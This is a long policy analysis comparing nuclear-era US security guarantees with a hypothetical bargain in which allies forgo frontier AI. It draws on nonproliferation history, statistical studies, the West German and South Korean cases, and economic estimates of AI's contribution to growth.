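# Why military security guarantees cannot replace the economic gains of frontier AI

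## What an ally would give up and what it would get in return

A security guarantee is a state's promise to defend another state against attack. The protector, in most of the cases relevant here, is the United States. Under some guarantees, the protector also threatens to retaliate with nuclear weapons on the ally's behalf, which is called extended deterrence or the nuclear umbrella. From the Cold War onwards, Washington also used the umbrella to discourage allies from building their own nuclear weapons. *Friendly Proliferation*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the exchange as American protection in return for a partner's explicit promise to renounce nuclear weapons.

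Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, help a chemist plan experiments and look for weaknesses in a computer network. A model that was at the frontier last year is ordinary now. An ally that went without frontier AI would still have AI, but not the best. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, calls the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium".

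Could the security guarantees that helped persuade American allies to forgo nuclear weapons also persuade them to forgo frontier AI? Most of these allies are middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) uses the term more broadly, for every OECD and middle-income nation except the United States and China. That includes Brazil and India, which have no American security guarantee. This section considers only formal treaty allies, namely Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO. Experts whom CSIS interviewed often added partners without a treaty, among them Taiwan, Israel, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Those partners would have more to gain from a new guarantee because they do not have one.

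### Four degrees of forgoing

"Forgoing frontier AI" can mean very different sacrifices. In the mildest version, the ally agrees not to train the most capable models and buys them from abroad like any other customer. Most allies are already in this position. American companies make the strongest models, and the United States and China together hold a large share of the top researchers, computing power and investment, as Winter-Levy notes. An ally that signed such a promise would give up the option of building these models later. It would lose the chance that one of its own firms might earn the rents (profits above the normal return) that go to the few suppliers, and the bargaining power that comes with being able to build. The value of that option is open to doubt, since Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) rates it unlikely that the next big jump in cyber capability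 will come from outside the United States or China.

Capped computing goes further, because the ally accepts a limit on the computing power that anyone on its territory may use. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) takes as a template a cap on the computing used to train a single system, and notes that models would keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. On that trend, after two years a laboratory under a fixed cap could train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well.

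A ceiling on chips would hurt more than a ceiling on training runs, because chips also run finished models. A country short of them has less AI to use in its hospitals and factories, whoever trained it. The ceiling could also be very low. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would let no one keep a cluster of more than 16 top-end chips (Nvidia's H100 or the equivalent) outside a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their draft compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

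An ally's access can also be delayed or filtered, so that its users get the models late, with some abilities switched off, or only with approval. Companies in the protector's own market faced a version of this in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme whose members get the most advanced models before the public does.

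At the end of September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving their new models to the AI Security Institute in Britain, a treaty ally. The institute is the government body that tests models for dangers. Officials argued that the United States should test the models first because the firms are American. Anthropic limited the institute's access to its Claude Mythos 5.1, and Washington reversed itself within weeks, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays British and American press reports. The dispute concerned a few government testers and cost British businesses nothing, but it shows how quickly a protector can impose or lift this kind of limit on a close ally.

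How much a delay hurts an ally depends on what else it can use in the meantime. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If that is right, an ally that had to wait much longer than seven months for American models would do about as well using Chinese ones, though many allies would be unwilling to use them.

The most severe degree is no access at all. The ally's users cannot use frontier models from any developer and must rely on open models or whatever domestic firms can build. In June 2026 the US government briefly put much of the world in a similar position when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its best models.

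Nuclear weapons capability has fewer intermediate levels than AI capability. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the bomb's strategic value is binary, since a state either has one or does not and even a crude one changes its position in the world, while the value of AI rises continuously with performance. This contrast is slightly too simple, because some states stay within months of a weapon without building it, a posture that specialists call latency. Still, a protector that asks an ally to forgo the bomb is asking for roughly one thing, whereas one that asks an ally to forgo frontier AI has to specify how much, and what it should fairly offer in return depends on that amount.

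### The argument in six steps

The case that a guarantee falls short runs as follows.

1. An ally gives something up willingly only if the protector offers it at least as much as it loses.
2. Giving up nuclear weapons costs an ally mainly security.
3. A security guarantee supplies security.
4. Giving up frontier AI costs an ally both security and income.
5. A security guarantee supplies no income.
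6. So a guarantee alone falls short of what an ally would lose by giving up frontier AI.

The argument depends mainly on the contrast between nuclear weapons and AI. Horowitz and Kahn draw this contrast to argue against an international agency for AI modeled on the atomic one, and they do not discuss security guarantees. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the use of fission that affects geopolitics is the weapon, whereas AI's most common uses are likely to be commercial. Finke similarly writes that the danger from AI resembles the danger from nuclear and biological weapons, but that the cost of restricting it looks more like the cost of environmental rules, which require a country to give up short-term economic gains.

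The word "mainly" is needed in the second step because protection did not always work by itself, even in the classic case. According to CSIS, the United States held West Germany, Japan and Sweden back from nuclear weapons with a mixture of extended deterrence and help for their civil nuclear programmes.

An ally that gives up frontier AI loses security as well as income. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that foreign states and criminal networks will get hold of near-leading AI through stolen models, near-frontier open systems and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. A country that defends itself with weaker AI than its attackers have then runs a security deficit. A guarantee is a poor remedy for this deficit because the threat of retaliation may deter a government, but a gang with a stolen model gives the protector little to retaliate against. Chatham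 House adds that siding with a superpower does not assure a country of the most advanced models in a crisis. The third step of the argument therefore holds for armed attack but is weaker for the threats that AI itself makes worse, which makes the overall argument stronger than its outline suggests.

The argument has other weaknesses. Horowitz and Kahn raise the possibility that open models slightly behind the leaders will be good enough for most business uses and for core military functions. If so, an ally that forgoes the frontier would lose little income or security. The fifth step also has a gap. A promise of defence puts no money in an ally's treasury, but an ally that trusts the promise can spend less on its own forces and invest the difference, as post-war Japan is usually said to have done.

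### Two readings of the conclusion

A little notation shows where the reasoning is tight and where it is loose. Let *s* stand for the security an ally loses by forgoing frontier AI, *y* for the income it loses, and *g* for what the protector's guarantee is worth to it, all measured as the money the ally's government would pay. The ally accepts the bargain if

*g* ≥ *s* + *y*.

An ally that gives up nuclear weapons loses almost no income (*y* is close to zero), so the guarantee only has to make up for lost security. With frontier AI, the guarantee also has to outweigh *y*, and the first five steps don't establish that it cannot. A guarantee provides no income, but it could still be worth at least as much to the ally as the income it gives up, since governments trade income for security every year when they pass a defence budget.

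The sixth step therefore has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a guarantee supplies no AI income, so an ally that accepted one would still lack the growth, industrial profit and discoveries it had passed up. This is close to true by definition, but a protector can use it to see what kind of thing to add to the offer. On the strong reading, no guarantee that a protector could credibly give would be worth the loss, so *g* is always smaller than *s* + *y*. That is a claim about magnitudes, and it could be true of one ally and false of another. A government that expects an invasion might give up a great deal of future growth for a firm promise of defence, while one with quiet borders would want economic compensation. It also depends on how much the ally forgoes. A small, rich country might lose almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models, but decades without access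 to them might cause losses greater than any military protection could make up for.

Japan, South Korea and most members of NATO already have the guarantee and have already renounced nuclear weapons, so the protector cannot easily win new concessions by offering the same promise again. For these allies, *g* includes only the value of new commitments, perhaps more troops or a larger say in nuclear planning. Those might be worth more today than twenty years ago. CSIS describes anxiety in South Korea about whether the umbrella will last and a crisis of confidence in parts of Europe. An anxious ally has reason to make concessions for reassurance, but also to discount new promises from a protector it has begun to doubt.

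### Allies that comply without an offer

The argument's first step covers only allies that give something up *willingly*, not those that comply because the protector threatens them. Such threats are common in nuclear history, and CSIS counts the threat to sever an alliance among Washington's traditional tools against allied bomb programmes. A threatened ally loses the guarantee, *g*, if it refuses and *s* + *y* if it complies, so it complies if *g* ≥ *s* + *y*. This is exactly the condition for a voluntary deal. But a voluntary deal leaves the ally at least as well off as before, while complying with a threat leaves it poorer, with nothing new in return and every reason to cheat or look for another protector. A guarantee might thus be enough to make an ally forgo frontier AI, because losing the guarantee would hurt more, but it would not compensate the ally for anything.

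Protectors also have harsher options. Under the draft treaty that MIRI summarises, signatories could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with trade restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyber or military action.

A government might also accept the loss because it fears the technology. MIRI's *The Coalition* compares the threat from superintelligence to the threat from Nazi Germany, which united the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, and concludes that states which saw the danger that way would join even their rivals in a costly halt. This fits the first step if the avoided danger counts as part of what the ally receives. But then fear persuades the ally, not the protector's guarantee, and an ally that does not share the fear gets nothing it values from the bargain. The comparison assumes that governments agree about the danger, and at present they do not.

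### Where the question arises

No government appears to have formally offered protection in exchange for forgoing frontier AI, at any of the four degrees. Washington's recent agreements run the other way. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom among them, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the supply chains behind AI. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), speaks of "building trusted capabilities across the participants" and proposes a working group on adopting the technology in key sectors. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco* stresses that it is non-binding, provides no funds and secures no share of chips, data centres or models for Europe. (The signatories write of "super intelligence", but The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI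 technology* (2026) explains that the White House requires officials to use the phrase for AI in general.)

European governments are not offering to give up frontier AI either. Five days earlier, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) had called for advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for the technology to be supervised, through mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

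The offer is hypothetical, and its terms would depend on the setting. In a nonproliferation pact, the protector would keep its own frontier models and ask its allies not to build any, much as the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. The ally would then fall behind its protector and possibly its own rivals. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that such a pact could hold. They argue that the nuclear regime works like an export cartel, which needs something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description, but chips fit it only partly, given the reports of large-scale smuggling to China.

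A treaty halting superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far better than humans at every mental task, would bind the protector too. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead it. If it held, an ally would not fall behind anybody at the frontier, so its loss of security, *s*, would shrink, but its loss of income would not. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan forgoes beneficial capabilities, although people could go on using existing AI. To attract reluctant states, they propose benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", which offers an economic good alongside protection. They also admit that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and Washington's talks with Beijing have not created it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the new dialogue restrains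 neither country and has no means of enforcement.

In the most common case, there is no negotiation. An ally's firms and ministries subscribe to American models because those are the best on sale, no domestic rival appears, and after a few years the country depends on systems it does not control. It gets nothing in return because nobody asked it to give anything up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that this kind of dependence exposes a country's economy, culture and politics to decisions made elsewhere, but advises against cutting ties, since middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole technology. Chatham House recommends that governments that choose to align with one superpower sign bilateral agreements where they can, setting out each side's obligations, guaranteeing access and specifying when either side may suspend the arrangement.

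## What the nuclear umbrella gave allies that renounced nuclear weapons

There is fairly good historical evidence that allies lost hardly any income by renouncing nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether an American guarantee alone made up for the security they lost, because the United States seldom offered only protection.

### Why a bomb earns no income

A nuclear warhead produces no goods or services. It sits in a bunker or a submarine, needs guards and repairs for decades, and serves its purpose as a deterrent if nobody ever fires it. The nuclear powers in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, also cannot lawfully export warheads, because they promised not to help other states get them.

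Nuclear weapons are also expensive, so a state that renounces them saves money, and its lost income, *y*, may even be negative. In January 2026, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told European audiences that going it alone would take 10% of GDP in defence spending, because 5% would never be enough (quoted in Dalton 2026, *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*). Rutte wanted to talk Europeans out of the idea, and his 10% includes conventional forces, so it is not an estimate of what an arsenal costs.

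Dalton argues that most nuclear-armed states have ended up paying for both nuclear weapons and soldiers, since nuclear weapons tend not to deter small attacks. Some governments have seen the bomb as a way to save money on soldiers. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's "New Look" relied more on nuclear weapons and less on ground troops.

Prestige is harder to measure in economic terms. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018), a history of American alliances and nuclear weapons, reports that Japanese officials complained that the NPT would deny nuclear weapons to rising powers like Japan while declining ones like Britain kept theirs. Their complaint was about rank, not lost sales or growth.

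Nuclear weapons might also give a country more weight in economic bargaining, but there is little evidence that they do. Britain had already tested a nuclear weapon when it invaded Egypt with France and Israel in 1956, and the United States still used economic coercion to force the invaders out. Pakistan did better in the 1980s, when the United States overlooked its nuclear programme, but Dalton attributes this to Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

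The strongest economic case for a weapons programme lies in the skills it shares with civil nuclear power. Enrichment raises the share of the fissile isotope in uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Both can supply a power station or a bomb. Yet a country can learn these skills without building weapons. Lanoszka's table of nuclear activity since 1945 has eight countries that ran enrichment or reprocessing plants with no recorded weapons programme, among them Belgium, the Netherlands, Canada and Japan. (He suspects that a few of the eight, Japan included, wanted the option of a bomb.)

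In the 1960s, engineers hoped to profit from nuclear explosions by using them to dig canals and harbours and to free natural gas from rock. If this had worked, states without the bomb would have missed out on a useful technology, so the drafters of the NPT promised them low-cost access to such explosions in Article V. No commercial industry ever developed. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", but it had used technology and material that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, and supplier countries responded with stricter export rules.

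### Article IV and Atoms for Peace

Allies that renounced nuclear weapons could still acquire civil nuclear technology. Under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, launched in the 1950s, the United States helped other countries acquire it. South Korea got a small reactor this way in 1956. It was too weak to generate electricity or make bomb material, and Korean scientists used it for research and to produce radioisotopes for hospitals and farms. The NPT later turned this practice into a general bargain. Article IV recognises every member's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, subject to the ban on weapons. Creedon (2026), in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, treats guaranteed access to nuclear power as one of the treaty's founding ideas, alongside the ban.

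Limits on access put some allies at a disadvantage. Japan wanted to depend less on imported oil and uranium by reprocessing its spent fuel at a plant in Tokai and developing breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they burn. Nearly all its spent fuel came from uranium enriched in the United States, so it needed American consent to reprocess it, while members of the European Community did not. Prime Minister Fukuda called the dispute "a life or death issue." In September 1977 the two governments agreed on a two-year trial at Tokai, and Japan postponed its breeder programme. South Korea faced tighter restrictions, as its agreements with Washington still ruled out reprocessing when Lanoszka wrote.

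These restrictions took away some of allies' independence in fuel supply but left them nuclear power. An ally that built the bomb would have risked more. Dalton points out that South Korea relies heavily on nuclear energy and hopes to export more reactors, so restrictions on its supplies and sales would hurt both its energy supply and its exports. Renouncing weapons therefore protects such a country's income.

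The United States has recently become more willing to share enrichment and reprocessing technology. Of the 42 American experts CSIS interviewed, 23 thought the old policy of denying it to allies was vanishing. They cited talks with South Korea over nuclear-powered submarines and a November 2025 declaration on nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. CSIS suggests that the United States may now trade access to the fuel cycle for industrial benefits. Some proposals for AI borrow from Atoms for Peace, but civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI. A government can run a reactor without building a warhead, whereas the same frontier model may serve a bank, a laboratory and an army.

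### What the statistics can and cannot settle

America's allies included many of the world's richest and most technically able countries, which had a real choice about whether to build nuclear weapons. Raw counts of the states that considered doing so are therefore a misleading measure of whether American protection reduced allies' interest in the bomb. By Lanoszka's count, more than half of the thirty or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945 aligned themselves with the United States. Five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them by the 1970s, against one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact.

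Statistical studies try to separate the effect of a guarantee from such differences. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combined a quantitative analysis across many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and found that guarantees significantly reduced the inclination to seek nuclear weapons. *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter, 2014) compared formal alliances, nuclear weapons based on the ally's soil and troops stationed there. It found that stationed troops strengthened the alliance's promise and curbed proliferation. Reiter also argues that an ally may refuse foreign nuclear weapons for fear that they will draw it into another country's war.

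According to Fuhrmann and Sechser's *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), an alliance with a nuclear power prevents armed conflict better than nuclear weapons stationed on an ally's territory. Narang found, in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, that allies with more precise and institutionalised nuclear pacts were less likely to pursue a bomb and spent less on defence. Those pacts may not have caused the lower spending, but it fits the idea that a trusted guarantee frees money for investment.

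Not all the results agree. Lanoszka describes one analysis in which allies with a nuclear protector were about as likely to have a weapons programme as states without one, though protection seemed to keep programmes from advancing. Another, a robustness test of many possible causes, found only a weak link between alliances and proliferation. Part of the trouble is that researchers usually sort states by whether they explored, pursued or acquired the bomb, and the line between exploring and pursuing is blurry. The common datasets count Indonesia as a proliferator because of what its leaders said, yet omit West Germany, Italy and Japan, which sought enrichment and reprocessing while fending off international scrutiny.

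A more basic weakness is that states do not give guarantees at random. Rapp-Hooper (2015), in *Absolute Alliances*, found that nuclear guarantees tend to form when protector and ally have exactly the same enemies. Washington refused Israel a formal guarantee, and Israel built the bomb. Comparing Israel with a country such as Norway therefore mixes the effect of the guarantee with the effect of each country's enemies.

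If the United States gave guarantees to stable, friendly countries that would never have wanted the bomb, the studies overrate the effect of those guarantees. If it gave them to countries in grave danger, which had the most reason to want the bomb, the studies underrate it. A state may also win a firmer promise by showing an interest in the bomb. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that proliferation and the credibility of guarantees affect each other.

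Allies under the umbrella often also received troops, aid, reactors and access to the American market. If a regression records only whether a treaty existed, its estimate of the treaty's effect will include the effects of these other benefits, so researchers have to examine individual cases to see which parts of the package mattered.

### West Germany

West Germany began to consider nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s. Its forces faced the Soviet army across a land border, so Eisenhower's plan to rely less on ground troops alarmed its government. Its fears grew when American newspapers reported plans for large US troop withdrawals from Europe. Shortly afterwards, West Germany joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons together.

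The United States answered with military offers. By 1966 it had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in western Europe. These were under American control, but allied aircraft would carry some of them in a war. It also proposed a jointly controlled nuclear fleet, which never came about, and NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group in which European members could learn about targeting and be consulted. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, explains that reassurance was so hard because a nuclear exchange would certainly have destroyed German territory, while the United States might have hoped to stay out of it. After the Soviet Union showed with Sputnik in 1957 that its missiles could reach America, Europeans had more reason to doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs.

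West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Scholars disagree about why. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy attributes its restraint to American coercion, above all the threat to abandon the alliance if Bonn pursued nuclear weapons. Lanoszka doubts that coercion was decisive. He finds that Washington struggled to turn its economic power into West German concessions in the 1960s, and that domestic politics better explains the decisions on the treaty. He also finds the coercion argument puzzling, because if fear of abandonment drives an ally towards the bomb, a threat of abandonment should drive it further.

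Fear of losing its protector can tempt an ally to start building a bomb, yet a threat to withdraw protection could also frighten it into stopping. The time a bomb takes to build may explain why. Most of the experts CSIS interviewed estimated that development would take a decade or more, and the ally would need protection during that time. If it lost its protector at the start, it would have neither the umbrella nor its own arsenal for years.

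West Germany also benefited economically from nuclear restraint. It kept a nuclear industry as well as American troops and the nuclear umbrella. It ran enrichment or reprocessing plants from 1964 onwards, and CSIS notes that Washington eventually agreed to share sensitive technology to avoid alienating a frontline ally.

### South Korea

South Korea had far less to bargain with. In the 1960s it hosted more than fifty thousand American troops and, at the peak, about a thousand American nuclear weapons, and the United States commanded its forces even in peacetime. It was poor and had only begun to industrialise. It sent some fifty thousand soldiers to fight in Vietnam, and in return received more American economic and military aid and new assurances about its own defence.

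In 1970 Washington openly sought to withdraw troops from South Korea and barely consulted Seoul. The number of American troops there fell by a third in the early 1970s, while the number of American nuclear weapons stayed about the same. South Korea studied the feasibility of a bomb in 1970 and by 1972 had a secret weapons programme, Project 890. The nuclear umbrella in the narrow sense had not changed, but Korean leaders judged the guarantee by the number of American troops. This fits the pattern in the nuclear age more broadly. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) finds that only very powerful states and weak states without an ironclad guarantee decide the bomb is essential.

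Once American officials discovered the programme, they pressed Seoul to end it. South Korea cancelled it in 1975 and ratified the NPT the same year. Lanoszka attributes this more to South Korea's non-military dependence on the United States than to any military threat. The United States was a major source of the nuclear technology and fuel that South Korea needed for its first large power station, the 500-megawatt Kori 1, and for the energy plans behind its growth. Refusing would have put the country's electricity and industry at risk as well as its defence. The programme was also young and easy to stop, so its cancellation is weak evidence of how Washington would fare against an advanced one.

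President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and in 1977 a Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States give South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was astonished, because South Korea already had a defence treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter later dropped the withdrawal, but South Korea continued to breach nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s.

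Bleek and Lorber also use South Korea to argue that guarantees work, and the two readings are compatible. Seoul started its programme when the guarantee weakened, which suggests that a firm guarantee had held it back. Once the programme existed, though, restoring the guarantee was not enough to end it, and economic pressure was a large part of what did.

### Whether protection ever worked alone

Lanoszka's other cases do not offer a clean example either. The table sets out his explanations.

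| Ally | What it did | Main explanation, according to Lanoszka |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Built the bomb and relies on American technology to maintain it | Fear of abandonment |
| France | Built a fully independent arsenal | Fear of abandonment |
| West Germany | Considered the bomb, ratified the NPT in 1975 | Domestic politics more than American pressure |
| Japan | Kept the option open, ratified the NPT in 1976 | Domestic politics and a favourable inspection agreement |
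| South Korea | Began a programme, cancelled it in 1975 | American pressure, helped by economic and technological dependence |
| Taiwan | Began a programme and evaded many American efforts to close it | Fear of abandonment as Washington drew closer to Beijing |
| Norway | Largely abstained | Domestic politics |
| Australia | Sought the bomb, then cancelled the project | Alarm at a promise without forces behind it, then a new Labor government |

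Sweden and Switzerland gave up their nuclear weapons programmes around 1970 without belonging to any alliance, so a treaty guarantee was not necessary for restraint. It was not sufficient either, since Britain and France built nuclear weapons while in NATO.

By Lanoszka's count, nine of fourteen NATO allies never considered a bomb. They are the best candidates for cases where protection worked alone, but they had economic support as well. Rapp-Hooper found that when American officials first wrote of "umbrella arrangements" in the 1940s, they meant economic programmes such as the Marshall Plan. The Truman administration's strategists concluded only in 1948 that aid would not be enough to hold back the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt 'America First'* (Panda, Narang and Vaddi, 2025) strongly defends the umbrella, but still credits American aid with helping European democracies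 to concentrate on growth behind it. Panda, Narang and Vaddi write that allies stayed non-nuclear and "built wealth instead". Japan adopted a version of that trade as its postwar strategy, staying lightly armed in exchange for protection.

Security guarantees were probably the main thing that kept allies from starting nuclear weapons programs, while economic leverage mattered more in getting them to stop. If AI follows the same pattern, a protector will find it easier to keep allies from training their first frontier model than to get an ally to close an existing national laboratory.

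### How the umbrella looks in 2026

Van Hooft lists what has shaken allies since 2025: the end of American aid to Ukraine, tariffs on friends and rivals, a threat to annex Greenland, which belongs to a NATO member, and a war against Iran that the United States and Israel began without notifying American allies. The administration then rebuked the allies for not sending ships to the Persian Gulf and threatened to leave NATO. According to Dalton, politicians or commentators in Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine now debate whether their countries should acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly all the experts in the CSIS study thought that allies had begun to hedge or soon would.

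Allies still want the umbrella, however. South Korea has asked Washington to explore nuclear sharing, and Poland wants to join NATO's existing arrangement. Creedon notes that the United States has finished replacing its bombs in Europe with a modernised version, which took ten years and about $10 billion. Van Hooft expects more states to make quiet technical preparations, buy long-range conventional missiles and look to France, whose president announced in March 2026 a larger arsenal and closer coordination with allies. He does not expect several states to race to build nuclear weapons, because they could hardly do so undetected.

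In its 2026 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon keeps its nuclear promise to NATO but asks Europeans to take on the conventional defence of their continent. West Germany and South Korea both grew anxious when American ground forces seemed likely to leave, even though the nuclear promise remained in place. If Lanoszka is right that allies judge a guarantee by the American troops behind it, the Pentagon is cutting the part they trust most.

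As the American security guarantee becomes less credible, threatening to withdraw it also gives Washington less leverage over allies. Dalton argues that Washington could once coerce allies by threatening to withdraw protection or impose sanctions, but that this power has waned and allies have probably already planned for the possibility that the United States will abandon them.

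## How much income an ally might lose, and what protection is worth

Allies that renounced nuclear weapons lost almost no income. How much an ally would lose by forgoing frontier AI depends on how much AI adds to growth, and economists' estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to more than 25 points. At the low end, ten years without AI would leave an ally 1.1% to 1.6% poorer than it might have been. At the high end, a single year without AI would leave it further behind than the average war would.

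### Estimates that count tasks

Many official forecasts build on a method that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He treats the economy as a list of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. The gain to the whole economy equals those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them, a result economists call Hulten's theorem. This is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

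Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect only a small part of the economy. According to *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), he took tasks that earn 20% of all wages as exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate only 23% of them, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. In his estimate, AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%, but labour is only a little over half of what a task costs, so the total cost falls by about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP) of at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his forecast for GDP growth at 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. GDP rises more than TFP because firms invest more when productivity improves.

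Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework and got a median estimate ten times as high, 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. Their range was 0.7% to 12.4%. They assumed that 60% of tasks are exposed to AI, that half of those are profitable to automate, and that labour savings are 40%. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the share of tasks that AI affects, which is 30% in theirs and 4.6% in the earlier one, and much less comes from the saving on each task.

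*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines why Acemoglu's total is so much lower than other economists' by going through his own list of the ways AI could raise productivity. One of those ways is creating new kinds of work, but Acemoglu says in the MIT article that nobody yet knows what the new tasks would be. His figures are also dated, because they draw on ratings of which tasks the language models of 2023 could speed up. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note, that the price of using certain frontier models has since fallen by more than 99%. Cheaper models make more tasks worth automating, so the 23% figure is probably too low now.

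The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has applied the method to each G7 member. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, use an average gain of 30%, based on experiments in which AI raised workers' output by 14% in customer service and by up to 56% in coding. Between 50% and 80% of tasks in finance and software are exposed to AI, but only 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. They consider three paths for adoption, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity, at the speed of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones.

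On these assumptions, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) in the United States and Britain over the next decade, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Japan and Italy. Japan gains less because the most exposed services make up about 15% of its economy, compared with a quarter in America, and because fewer of its firms are likely to adopt AI. Even the top figure has a precedent, since information technology added 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth in the boom of the mid-1990s. But another 1.3 points would triple the G7's recent rate, which was only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026).

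Cerutti and colleagues instead feed assumed TFP gains into a model of the world economy, scaling the gains by each region's exposure to AI and preparedness for it. If AI does well, GDP after ten years is 4.4% higher in the EU and Switzerland and 4.7% higher in the other advanced economies apart from the United States. If it does poorly, the gains are 1.5% and 1.6%. That adds roughly 0.45 or 0.15 percentage points a year to GDP growth in the regions where most American allies are.

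### Models of explosive growth

The estimates above assume that AI makes some human work cheaper. Estimates that assume AI could do the work itself are much larger. In standard growth theory, a country can use its income to buy more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If AI systems replaced workers, the country could buy more machines and more AI labour, and the extra output would pay for still more of both. If AI also did research, technology would improve faster as the economy grew, and the growth rate would rise.

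*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews these models and finds that they consistently predict explosive growth, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries, when AI can replace people in most or all tasks. It cites Tom Davidson, who estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if AI becomes advanced enough. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year.

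*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, connects investment in computing, progress in chips and software, and the share of tasks AI can do. Users choose the assumptions, so the model has no single yearly forecast. One of the most important settings is the "FLOP gap", named after a unit of computing. If the gap is small, AI takes over a large share of tasks soon after computing power crosses a threshold, while a large gap means automation needs far more computing before it speeds up. *GATE* also accounts for limits on how fast the stock of chips can grow, such as supply chains and the heat chips give off.

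Barhoumi and colleagues explain why growth could stay modest even with very capable AI. Most production needs several kinds of work at once. Even if software could design a bridge in an afternoon, builders would still have to pour the concrete, which would limit how fast the bridge could be finished. Research has similar limits, because ideas get harder to find and somebody has to test them. Barhoumi and colleagues also point to interest rates. People who expected to be several times richer in ten years would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates. Current rates give little sign that investors expect such growth soon, though investors could be wrong.

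The table sets the estimates side by side. The measures differ slightly, since labour productivity and GDP usually rise by more than TFP.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI affects 4.6% of the economy | about 0.07 points (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI affects 30% of tasks | about 0.7 points (TFP) |
| Cerutti and colleagues, low case | Modest gains, scaled by exposure and preparedness | about 0.15 points (GDP, allied regions) |
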